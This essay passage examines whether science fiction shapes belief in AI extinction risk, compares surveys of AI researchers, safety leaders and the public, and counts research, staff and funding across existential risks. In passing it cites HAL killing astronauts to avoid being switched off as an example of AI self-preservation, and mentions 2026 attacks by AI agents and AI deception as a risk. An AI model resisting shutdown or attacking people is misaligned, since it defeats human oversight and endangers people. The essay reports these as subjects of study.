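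The Future of Life Institute now supports fiction about AI. Scientific American reports that the institute runs a competition for teams who imagine friendly futures with AI, and that it helped set up a contest for television scripts about fair uses of the technology. One winning script is set in a town where AI serves every resident equally well until someone commits a murder. Javorsky reasons that people can't reduce risks, or work toward good futures, that they can't imagine.

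### What researchers have measured

Neither claim has much direct evidence. Bode (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, wrote that researchers know relatively little about whether stories about AI influence the public at all. In 2018, Kevin Young and Carpenter published an experiment on attitudes to weapons, which they summarise on the website Good Authority. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, tested the effect of a single film.

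Other researchers have used surveys and interviews. A survey from February 2024 covered two technologies that are familiar from films but don't yet exist. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) followed the same people over time. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) used interviews with students.

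| Study | People | What the researchers measured | What they assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Carpenter | 1,000 Americans, a representative sample | Attitudes to autonomous weapons | The name for the weapons and the order of the questions |
| Appel and colleagues | 56 students | Ideas about humanlike care robots and willingness to use them | Which film people watched |
| The 2024 survey | 1,015 American adults | Support for mind uploading and terraforming, and belief that people will develop them | Nothing |
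| Brewer and colleagues | A representative American online panel | Change in support for AI | Nothing |
| Vicsek and Pinter | 60 students in Budapest | Futures with AI that people can imagine, and those they expect | Nothing |

None of these researchers asked people for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Vicsek and Pinter came closest, because their students talked about machine takeovers and whether to expect them. Only the first two studies in the table can show cause and effect. In the others, people who watch a lot of science fiction may differ from everyone else for reasons unrelated to what they watch.

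Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse the campaigners of using popular films to scare the public. Young and Carpenter wanted to settle this argument. They asked everyone in their sample which of a list of popular science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their opinion of the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards.

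Neither the reminder nor the name "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only the people who had seen the most science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and they were more opposed still if they had just answered the questions about films. Young and Carpenter describe the effect among fans as strong but give no figure for it in their summary.

An earlier poll of 1,000 Americans, in 2013, also found that the name made little difference. Half the respondents read about "killer robots" and half about "autonomous weapons", and the difference between their answers was within the margin of error. Overall, 55% opposed the weapons. This is evidence against both claims about fiction, at least for this subject and for ordinary citizens, because the phrase "killer robots" neither frightened people nor led them to treat the weapons as a joke.

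However, an experiment like this can only detect the effect of a fresh reminder, and someone who has known *The Terminator* since childhood may not need one. If films had already influenced everybody in the sample, the two halves would give the same answers and the experiment would miss that influence. Young and Carpenter also point out that few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their opposition in their own words. Most gave moral or tactical reasons. But people often don't know where their fears come from, so these explanations don't rule out the influence of science fiction.

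The result for fans matters more to the appeal explanation than the result for the public, because the explanation is about a small group of programmers and philosophers. Hardly anyone claims that the average American took up AI risk because of a film. Yudkowsky's argument about the Vinge character suggests that some of the programmers and philosophers knew science fiction very well. If fiction affects only people who know it that well, it could have influenced the founders of the field without influencing the general public. This is a guess based on a result about weapons from a small part of one sample, but it would be worth testing.

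Experiments on ordinary stories make it plausible that science fiction influences belief in AI risk. Appel and colleagues summarise several in which people read a story containing true and false information, then used both to answer quiz questions about the real world. In one study, readers still did this when the story had a fantastical setting, but less often than when the setting was mundane, perhaps because they were more careful about what they took from the fantastical story.

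For their own experiment, the researchers showed 29 students *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his care robot. Another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film from the same year about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. The two groups found their films equally absorbing. Those who had watched the robot film said they had a clearer idea of what such robots do than the other group did, by one point on a five-point scale. Two weeks later the difference was still 0.97 points.

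The film did not clearly change students' willingness to use such a robot. The difference was 0.16 points just after the film and 0.12 two weeks later, and neither was statistically significant. With so few students, the immediate effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds. Appel and colleagues did find an indirect effect of 0.30 points. The film made the idea of a robot clearer, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted better with their values, and those students were more willing to use one. But the later links in this chain are only correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned only the film.

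This is good evidence that one film can give people a definite picture of a machine they have never encountered, and that the picture lasts at least two weeks. The experiment did not test whether such a picture also makes a scenario seem more probable, as the availability heuristic would suggest. *Robot and Frank* is also a gentle film, and the researchers accept that one about dangerous technology and human arrogance might have had a more negative effect.

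Respondents to the 2024 survey said how often they watched science fiction and how likely they thought it was that people would develop mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and terraforming (making another planet habitable). For each step up a four-step scale of viewing, belief in terraforming was 0.08 points higher on a scale from 0 to 3. The overall link between viewing and belief in mind uploading was not significant. The link with how closely people followed science and technology news was stronger, at 0.29 points per step for both technologies. So if the media make strange technologies seem more likely, news may have a larger effect than films.

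The viewers were also keener on the technologies. Each step up in viewing went with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 more for terraforming, on a scale from 0 to 4. This counts against the view that science fiction mainly teaches people to be afraid, since writers have often given mind uploading a horrible outcome. In one episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a man keeps copied minds as prisoners and servants. Researchers have also found that science-fiction viewers are more favourable to gene editing and to AI itself. The 1992 film *The Lawnmower Man* was a horror story about virtual reality, yet it helped to make people enthusiastic about developing it. But the survey can't show whether the viewing or the support came first, because people who already like the idea of new technology may choose to watch more science fiction.

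Brewer and colleagues were better able to separate the two because they measured the same people's support for AI more than once. Following technology news predicted a rise in support. Science-fiction viewing was related to a change in support only in combination with other factors, such as how much people followed the news or talked about technology. During the study, from March to October 2020, 55% of news items about AI presented it as a tool of progress and 33% as something that could get out of control.

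In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers tested such a combination by showing people pictures of AI with text that presented it as progress or as a danger. The pictures showed either menacing characters such as Skynet or friendly helper robots. Support was lowest among those who saw the menacing pictures with the text about danger, and highest among those who saw the helpers with the text about progress. A picture of Skynet may therefore reinforce an argument that people read alongside it. If so, the Terminators in early articles about AI risk could have made the danger more frightening to some readers while embarrassing the scientists.

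To study what people do with these stories, Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 30 students in 2021 and 2022 and another 30 in 2024 and 2025, after the release of ChatGPT. They excluded anyone who studied science or engineering or worked in IT. The students first imagined a very good and a very bad future with AI, regardless of how likely each was. In another part of the interview, they said what they actually expected.

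Fifty of the 60 interviewees mentioned science fiction without being asked, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight students said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves, which is a reason not to rely too much on the explanations people gave Young and Carpenter. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student said. More than half found a bad future easier to describe than a good one. Their bad futures had plots, with uprisings and machine dictatorships, while their good ones were mostly about household chores. The interview question probably encouraged film-like answers, because it asked for a very bad future with robots in it.

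Most of the students, however, thought that the films contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. Only two called science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. The students typically put anything like a machine takeover 100 to 200 years away. A few had reacted against the films' gloom by becoming more positive about AI.

Vicsek and Pinter conclude that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble the plot of a film. A danger two centuries away gives people little reason to change career or write to a politician, so a film can make AI risk familiar without making it urgent. This would explain why so few people worked on the problem even though the films were so popular. But the evidence comes from interviews with 60 students in one city, and interviews can't show what the students would have thought if they had never heard of the films.

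None of the participants in these studies were AI researchers, so the results can't show whether films deterred academics. It would not be hard to test this by giving two groups of computer scientists the same article about AI risk, one with a picture of a Terminator and the other with a picture of a data centre, and asking whether they would supervise a thesis on the subject. A film's effect on beliefs about extinction would not be hard to measure either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, before and after they heard the arguments, on how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and how much priority it deserved. Researchers could do the same at a cinema, with an audience at a different film for comparison.

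### Whether the films would have been enough

Even if films change few people's opinions, they have made the idea of dangerous AI familiar to almost everyone. The sceptical forum reader who replied to Matthews argued that the AI safety movement could therefore take little credit for spreading it. The reader asked whether Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contained many ideas that *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) hadn't broadly covered.

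In the film *2001*, the ship's computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. This is close to a central point in the theory of AI risk, that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Millions of people had seen the film decades before Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*.

But a viewer could easily conclude that HAL had gone mad, or that Skynet was evil, and that sensible engineers would build something better. None of the three films explains how ordinary training might give a machine the wrong goal, and researchers needed such an explanation before they could design experiments like those on o3.

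The dates are also a problem for the reader's argument. *The Terminator* was 30 years old in 2014, when the field still consisted of a few small institutes, and large grants came only later. If a familiar story were enough to attract researchers and donors, they should have arrived in the 1980s or 1990s. The delay fits Critch and Krueger's complaint better, although for most of that time AI systems were also so weak that scientists had little reason to worry about them.

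The films may still have made a difference that nobody can measure. Paul Scharre, who has written a book about autonomous weapons, is struck by how much the *Terminator* films influence that debate. In a passage quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, he wonders whether people would fear such weapons at all if Cameron had never made the films. The survey results suggest that most would, since the fear was just as common among people with no fresh reminder of the films, but everyone surveyed had grown up in a world where the films existed.

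The forum reader gave language models some of the credit as well as films. This is plausible for the years since 2022, because ChatGPT gave people a talking computer when they already knew stories about what talking computers might do. But language models can't explain the interest before then, when Open Philanthropy was already making grants and most of the public hadn't heard of these models. Films alone don't explain it either, since Karnofsky was still sceptical years after *The Terminator* came out.

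Experience with real AI may now be weakening the influence of the films. In Vicsek and Pinter's first set of interviews, students often relied mainly on science fiction. By the second set, many had used ChatGPT or similar programs, and they drew more on that experience. A few said it made the films look more realistic, and others said it showed how exaggerated they were. On the whole, their attention moved toward misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by machines.

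## What AI researchers and the public say they fear

AI researchers also rank misinformation and lost jobs high among their worries, and the Budapest students talked about both more once they had used ChatGPT. If concern about AI risk were only a subculture's fashion, researchers outside that subculture should not share it. The results of two large surveys seem to conflict on whether they do. In one, about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In the other, half of researchers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similar at 5% or more.

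### Two questions for AI researchers

The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and received 4,260 usable questionnaires. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" People answered in June and July 2024, so none of them had seen the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

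Of these respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer to that question. The team sorted the answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Another 5.1% mentioned hype, and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want. Existential risk was mentioned by 3.4%, or about 125 people.

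That figure depends partly on how the team categorized the answers, but under any grouping most researchers named something other than existential risk. An answer about "Rogue AI taking over" counted as existential risk, but one about the eventual disempowerment of humans went into a separate category with 1.0%. Advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) were also separate. Adding all of these to existential risk and to alignment and control gives at most 12%, slightly more than malicious use, though some of those answers probably had nothing to do with extinction. Combining categories also raises the totals for other worries, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

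The response rate was low. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Usable responses came to 4.3% of invitations. The researchers accept that people who chose to answer are unlikely to be typical of the field.

The other survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), came from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 the researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in one of six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. They asked each person for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using one of three versions of the question chosen at random.

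| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The answers are also inconsistent, because the median for extinction from losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. The first is only one form of the second, so it can't be more likely. Perhaps people find extinction easier to imagine when given a specific cause. The difference in opinion may be smaller than the medians suggest, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small change of opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

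### How both results can be true

A researcher might be sure that criminals will use AI to defraud people this year and also think there is a 5% chance that AI will one day cause human extinction. She could honestly answer "malicious use" when UCL asks for her greatest worry and "5%" when AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction.

Now suppose that 100 researchers take both surveys:

- Three think extinction has a 50% chance and name it as their greatest worry.
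- Another 47 put the chance at 5% or 10% but name something else.
- The remaining 50 put it at 1% or less and name something else.

Half of AI researchers give extinction a chance of 5% or more, and 3% name it as their greatest worry. A newspaper could accurately report either that half of them see a real chance of extinction or that 97% worry more about something else.

The 47 researchers' answers are still puzzling. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, far more than fraud is likely to cause. An effective altruist would tell these researchers they are worrying about the wrong thing. The researchers could reply that it is reasonable to worry most about harms that are close, likely and within their power to prevent. Or they may not believe the 5% figure, and may have given it only because they were asked for a number.

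The AI Impacts survey shows some of the same pattern. Grace and colleagues listed 11 possible harms from AI, and 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 73% said the same about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. Researchers can evidently take extinction seriously and also be very concerned about deepfakes.

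In a newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), specialists also ranked risks differently depending on the question. The researchers questioned 272 experts on AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be over the next five years, and chose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 20th for severity but eighth as a concern. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or at designing weapons, tied for first on severity, but only 21.6% of the experts put them among their top three concerns, while 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks.

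Part of this difference may come from who answered each question, because the experts rated severity only for risks they knew about but chose their concerns from the whole list. The study also doesn't provide a newer estimate of extinction risk, because it defines "catastrophe" too broadly. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% if nobody takes new precautions, but that could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

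### Objections to asking about extinction

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of the questions come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that a machine able to outperform humans at every task will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich would rather see money spent on careful study of each risk, which he doubts most respondents to such surveys have done.

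Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, did take part and regretted it. He objects that the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction, and he thinks such vague ideas draw attention away from more urgent problems.

Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to only part of the survey. One question asked people to assume that such a machine will exist and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes, with human extinction as the example, was 5%. The three questions about extinction in the table didn't ask people to assume this, and their medians were 5% or 10%. But people answered them after the other question, which may have influenced their answers.

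The rest of the objection is harder to answer. Asking for the probability of extinction suggests the idea to people who might never have raised it. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that there should be at least one survey of whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she adds that the answers disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. She also concedes that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about other issues, and that some respondents had something other than literal extinction in mind.

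Dietterich's refusal suggests another possible distortion, since the median will be too high if sceptics are more likely than worried people to decline. Grace's team tried to prevent this by telling people only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, which limits how many could have reacted as Dietterich did.

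Grace's best evidence against the charge that worried people inflated the result comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI. They had no cause to promote, and their median was also 5%. But their answers make the 5% look less like an expert judgement, because a number thought up on the spot is poor evidence about the danger, and one of the descriptions they could choose was "I can't remember thinking about this".

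Such estimates can also change with the wording of the question. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in the form "one in X", after seeing examples such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median was roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

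Grace doubts that AI researchers would change their answers so much. She knows of only one study that found this effect. And someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to write a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. But her own respondents were sensitive to wording on other subjects. As a group, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation, they gave 2116 as the date, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

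### People who already work on the danger

Leaders in AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%.

The 59 AI safety researchers surveyed know the arguments far better than most AI researchers do, but they are not a random sample of the people who have considered them. Suppose 1,000 people study the case for AI risk. 900 conclude that the chance of disaster is 2% and go back to their old jobs, while 100 conclude that it is 25% and go to work on AI safety. A survey of the field will then find a median of 25%, although the median among everyone who studied the case is 2%. Something like this seems to have happened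 in the real survey, since none of the 59 gave a figure below 5%, the median among AI researchers in general.

People also choose their work this way in fields where the danger is certainly real. Someone who thought earthquakes were harmless would be unlikely to become an earthquake engineer. This selection effect makes the 25% weak evidence of how convincing the case is to people who hear it, but it doesn't make the leaders' arguments any worse.

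Some of the 59 also had something milder than extinction in mind. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which this person thought might not make the future bad. Most definitions of existential catastrophe would not include disempowerment if the future still went well.

The audience at a talk can be even less typical than the members of a profession. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people at the Harvard book talk in March 2026 gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before hearing the speakers, and the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. They had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction, and were probably no better informed than the safety leaders. Slightly different wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain some of the gap between their answers and those of the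 researchers in 2023.

The same problem affects comparisons among AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. The arguments may persuade people who encounter them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them. Researchers could test this by giving the arguments to a random half of a group of AI scientists and then comparing how worried the two halves are.

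### What the public fears

Surveys of researchers usually ask about AI alone, but two polls of British adults compared it with other possible causes of human extinction. In 2023 the polling company YouGov showed people a list of causes and let them choose up to three. In the summer of 2024 the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 people to write down, without seeing a list, the three most likely causes in the next 100 years.

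| Cause of extinction | Chosen from YouGov's list, 2023 | Written down without a list, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 20% | 25% |
| AI or robots | 17% | 9% |

AI came last of these five in both polls, and about half as many people mentioned it when they had to think of it themselves. The fall is striking because nearly all the people in the 2024 poll gave three answers, while YouGov's chose about two on average, so most percentages should have risen. The figure for nuclear weapons also fell, but many people in 2024 wrote "war", which Rethink Priorities counted separately. When another organisation asked similar open questions, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI.

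Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations for the difference between the polls. People may not think of the idea until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but worry that it would sound silly, until they see it on a list and feel reassured that it is an acceptable answer. If the second explanation is right, members of the public feel an embarrassment similar to the one researchers have described.

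When a survey mentions AI and asks for a probability, the public can seem more worried than the researchers. In an earlier survey by the same organisation, Americans gave a median of about 15% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, though the most common answer was about 1%. A campaigner could therefore say that Americans think extinction from AI is three times as likely as AI researchers do, while a sceptic could say that nine in ten British people don't think of it.

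British people and AI researchers largely agree about harms short of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, and both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed more about the benefits. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

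### How the answers fit the three explanations

If the subject's appeal explained the attention it gets, concern would be common among people who enjoy abstract puzzles and science fiction and rare among others. The UCL result fits this fairly well, since only 3.4% of people who work with AI named existential risk as their main worry. The AI Impacts result does not, because people with no particular interest in the subject still gave extinction a 5% chance. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers for the UCL team, suggests in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the language of existential risk has spread beyond a Silicon Valley niche. Karanam also thinks that worries about extinction are only a small part of what researchers fear.

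The public's answers don't fit well with the idea that films made AI risk seem likely. Almost everyone knows a story about murderous machines, but only 9% of British people named AI as a danger without a prompt, while 25% named asteroids or other cosmic events. There are films about asteroids too, so familiarity from films doesn't explain why people named cosmic events so much more often than AI.

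If money or company marketing had created the fear, it should be strongest among the people whom donors and companies pay. The safety leaders' answers are consistent with this, but the selection effect would produce the same result. Researchers at AI companies are a better test. In the AI Impacts survey, industry and university researchers both gave a median of 5%, and Karanam reports that about the same share of each group named existential risk. Company researchers were more likely than academics to name hype as their main worry (7% versus 4%).

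Money may still have made the researchers' worry more visible. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and the first survey in the series, from 2016, was among the 20 most discussed scientific papers of 2017. Grace says she had little reason to please funders, because money for such surveys was easy to find. But a funder can influence the news just by paying for a survey that asks about extinction, whatever the answers are.

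If the argument-and-evidence explanation is right, researchers who expect more powerful AI should worry more about it. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the team left undefined, was inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who did not. These differences fit the explanation, but 95% of those who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable still worried more about something other than existential risk or alignment.

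Researchers' concern did not grow between 2022 and 2023, even though AI improved. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two AI Impacts surveys, and researchers brought forward their date for machines that outperform people at every task by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. But the median probability of extinction stayed the same on both questions asked in both years, and the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The new models apparently changed researchers' minds about how fast AI was improving but not about how dangerous it would be. The median for extremely bad outcomes was already 5% in 2016, before the language models and most of the large grants, so neither can have created the researchers' concern.

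These surveys are too old to show whether later events, such as the attacks by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's agents in 2026, have changed researchers' minds. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) put the extinction question to 241 language models and still compared their answers with human answers from 2023.

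## How research effort is divided among existential risks

Someone can worry about AI, nuclear war and pandemics all at once without spending any time or money on them, so surveys of what people worry about don't show how these limited resources are divided. Anyone who claims that AI risk gets too much time and money has to measure how much it and the other existential risks get, and have some idea of what a good division would look like.

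### How problems compete for attention

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk treated public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in what they called public arenas, such as newspapers, parliaments and charitable foundations. Each arena has a carrying capacity, the number of problems it can handle at once. A newspaper has one front page, and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. Ordinary people also have limited time, money and what Hilgartner and Bosk called "surplus compassion" for troubles outside their own lives.

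A problem is more likely to win public attention if it is dramatic, new, in keeping with the culture and politics of the day, and suited to the routines of the organisations that would have to take it up. Novelty helps because audiences tire of hearing the same warning. A problem also needs people to promote it. Its seriousness matters less than one might hope. Onono, Rutherford and colleagues (2020) point out in *Political prioritization and the competing definitions of adolescent pregnancy in Kenya* that the topics on the public agenda are often neither the largest nor the gravest.

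Bad timing can reduce the attention that even a dramatic story gets. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, describe how American campaigners found StarLink, a genetically modified corn approved only for animal feed, in taco shells in September 2000. Kraft recalled the shells nationwide. Press attention to modified crops reached a record but was still modest compared with attention to other subjects, partly because reporters were covering a very close presidential election and then the disputed count in Florida.

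*Junk News Bubbles* (Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues, 2020) expresses part of the model as an equation. A problem's share of attention in the next period equals its present share, plus its latest change multiplied by a number α, plus a random amount that stands for drama, culture and organisations. No share can fall below zero, and the shares always add up to 100%. Suppose AI risk has just risen from 10% to 15%, and α is 0.8. Without the random amount, it will rise another four points to 19%, and the other problems will lose four points between them. When α is high, problems that are already gaining attention get a large further boost, and crazes come and go quickly.

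Castaldo and colleagues call this a toy model and did not mean it to fit real data, but it illustrates pure fashion, in which attention fades as fast as it rose. AI risk has kept its following since 2014, so fashion alone can't explain the attention it gets.

AI has most of the advantages that Hilgartner and Bosk list. The danger is dramatic, each new model makes it news again, and audiences know the story from films. Nuclear war is just as dramatic, and more people name it as a likely cause of extinction, but the public has been hearing about it for 80 years. Interest in pandemics depends on outbreaks. Climate change happens too slowly to make the news on most days, and scientists' warnings about it drew little public attention until the extraordinary heat and drought of summer 1988. Sheldon Ungar, a sociologist who studies how climate change became a public issue, argues that luck in the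 timing of events can be critical.

The model predicts that the food supply after a catastrophe should get the least attention of the five, and very little overall. Researchers ask what people would eat if a huge volcanic eruption or the smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sunlight that crops need, and they investigate foods such as leaves and protein from microbes. The subject isn't dramatic until another disaster has already happened, and there is no famous film about it. It probably does get little attention from the public, but it has received a surprising amount in the academic literature on existential risk.

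One weakness of the model as an explanation of why AI gets attention is that its four principles can be made to fit almost any result. They describe advantages that the leading risk might have, without weighting them. If nuclear war had received the most attention, someone could have credited its drama and its place in Cold War culture.

### What the literature on existential risk covers

Jehn and colleagues made the first systematic count of this literature. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They grouped the documents by comparing reference lists, because papers that cite the same works are probably about similar subjects. A shared reference counted for less if many papers cited it. About half of the documents had too little in common with the rest to be grouped.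 Jehn and colleagues then read titles and abstracts and removed whole groups that used the words in another sense, such as the threat an illness poses to one patient's life. They based their review on the remaining 1,105 documents.

Those fell into ten clusters:

- foundations of the field
- artificial intelligence
- climate change
- governance
- pandemics
- transhumanism, the idea of using science to overcome human limits
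- reasoning and risk
- global resilience and food security
- risk management and mitigation
- emerging biotechnologies

AI had the most papers, with climate change a close second. This supports the complaint that people who study existential risk put AI first, but the lead is much smaller than talk of a fixation on AI would suggest. Several of the AI papers argue that the danger is overstated and that biotechnology or nuclear weapons deserve the effort instead, and others are about the ethics of digital minds or the effects of AI on society today.

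The shares of the clusters stayed fairly similar as yearly output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. The main changes were a decline in governance papers, the arrival of food security in 2015 and a rise in pandemic papers in 2020. AI's share did not rise much, even though *Superintelligence*, the first large AI grants and ChatGPT all appeared during that period. This suggests that AI was not pushing the other subjects out of this literature.

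Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, even though scientists have studied it for about as long as they have studied climate change. A handful of papers on it appear elsewhere in the results, including one that concludes that 100 warheads would be enough for a country to deter any enemy. Papers on food often mention nuclear war, but mainly as a reason to study food.

A few determined people can produce much of the research in a small field. In the food cluster, a small group of authors wrote most of the papers, and nearly all the later work builds on two studies from 2015. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most documents in the whole existential risk literature, and many of the other leading authors also write about food. Most of the leading authors work or worked at one of four organisations: the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute,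 Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Bostrom's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the publications. About three-quarters of all authors are men, including the ten most prolific.

The numbers are so small that the division of papers among subjects depends partly on which subjects a few dozen people happened to choose. If one new institute had hired six productive nuclear specialists in 2015 and encouraged them to use the phrase "existential risk", nuclear war might well have had a cluster too.

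### Why the search misses most of the relevant work

Bostrom's work established both search terms, so researchers who came to AI risk through his writing use them. Climate scientists, nuclear strategists and epidemiologists already had their own terms, and most saw no reason to change them. A physicist who calculates how far soot from burning cities would cool the earth can spend a career writing about "nuclear winter" without ever using the term "existential risk".

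The search therefore found nearly everything written by people who see themselves as studying existential risk, but only a little of the other research on the same dangers. Jehn and colleagues wanted to follow the research that uses the two terms, and they say the literature relevant to these risks is much larger. Most nuclear research doesn't connect to the papers they found, because the two share too few references.

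The method also works poorly for some papers that do use the phrase. Most of those in the pandemics cluster use it only loosely, to mean that a disease is very dangerous. Only two papers in the climate cluster discuss what an existential risk from climate change would be. One uses temperature alone, classing warming of more than 3 °C as catastrophic and more than 5 °C as beyond catastrophic. *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord's survey of all the main existential risks, ended up in the food cluster, presumably because it cites so widely.

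These counts show that one academic community, whose founders were particularly interested in AI, writes more about AI than about nuclear war, but not that the world neglects nuclear war in favour of AI.

### People and money

A count posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025 put the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about 1,100, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and campaigning. About 135 of the people listed worked for three public bodies: Britain's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Another 110 or so worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most of the rest were at charities, universities and small companies.

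The author estimated these figures from organisations' websites, and readers soon found errors in both directions. Someone from Russell's centre at Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, not 10, and added that many academics work on safety without belonging to an organisation that uses the word. Someone at a Cambridge institute said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. The count also missed many Chinese groups. The true figure could easily be twice as high, though that would still be small for a subject that presidents and popes discuss.

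The number of people working on AI safety is probably rising fast. A forum post predicted that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number of people in the whole field in 2025. Not all of these fellows will find jobs in the field.

A similar headcount would be of little use for biosecurity or nuclear risk, because most people in those fields work for health agencies, laboratories, armed forces or foreign ministries, and few of them would describe their job as reducing existential risk.

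How funding is divided depends heavily on whose spending is counted. AI receives by far the most money from philanthropists. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI and $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, and $351 million and $65 million in 2025, so its AI grants were between five and six times as large in both years. By early autumn 2026 it had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity, and it expects to commit $1 billion or more to AI over the whole year.

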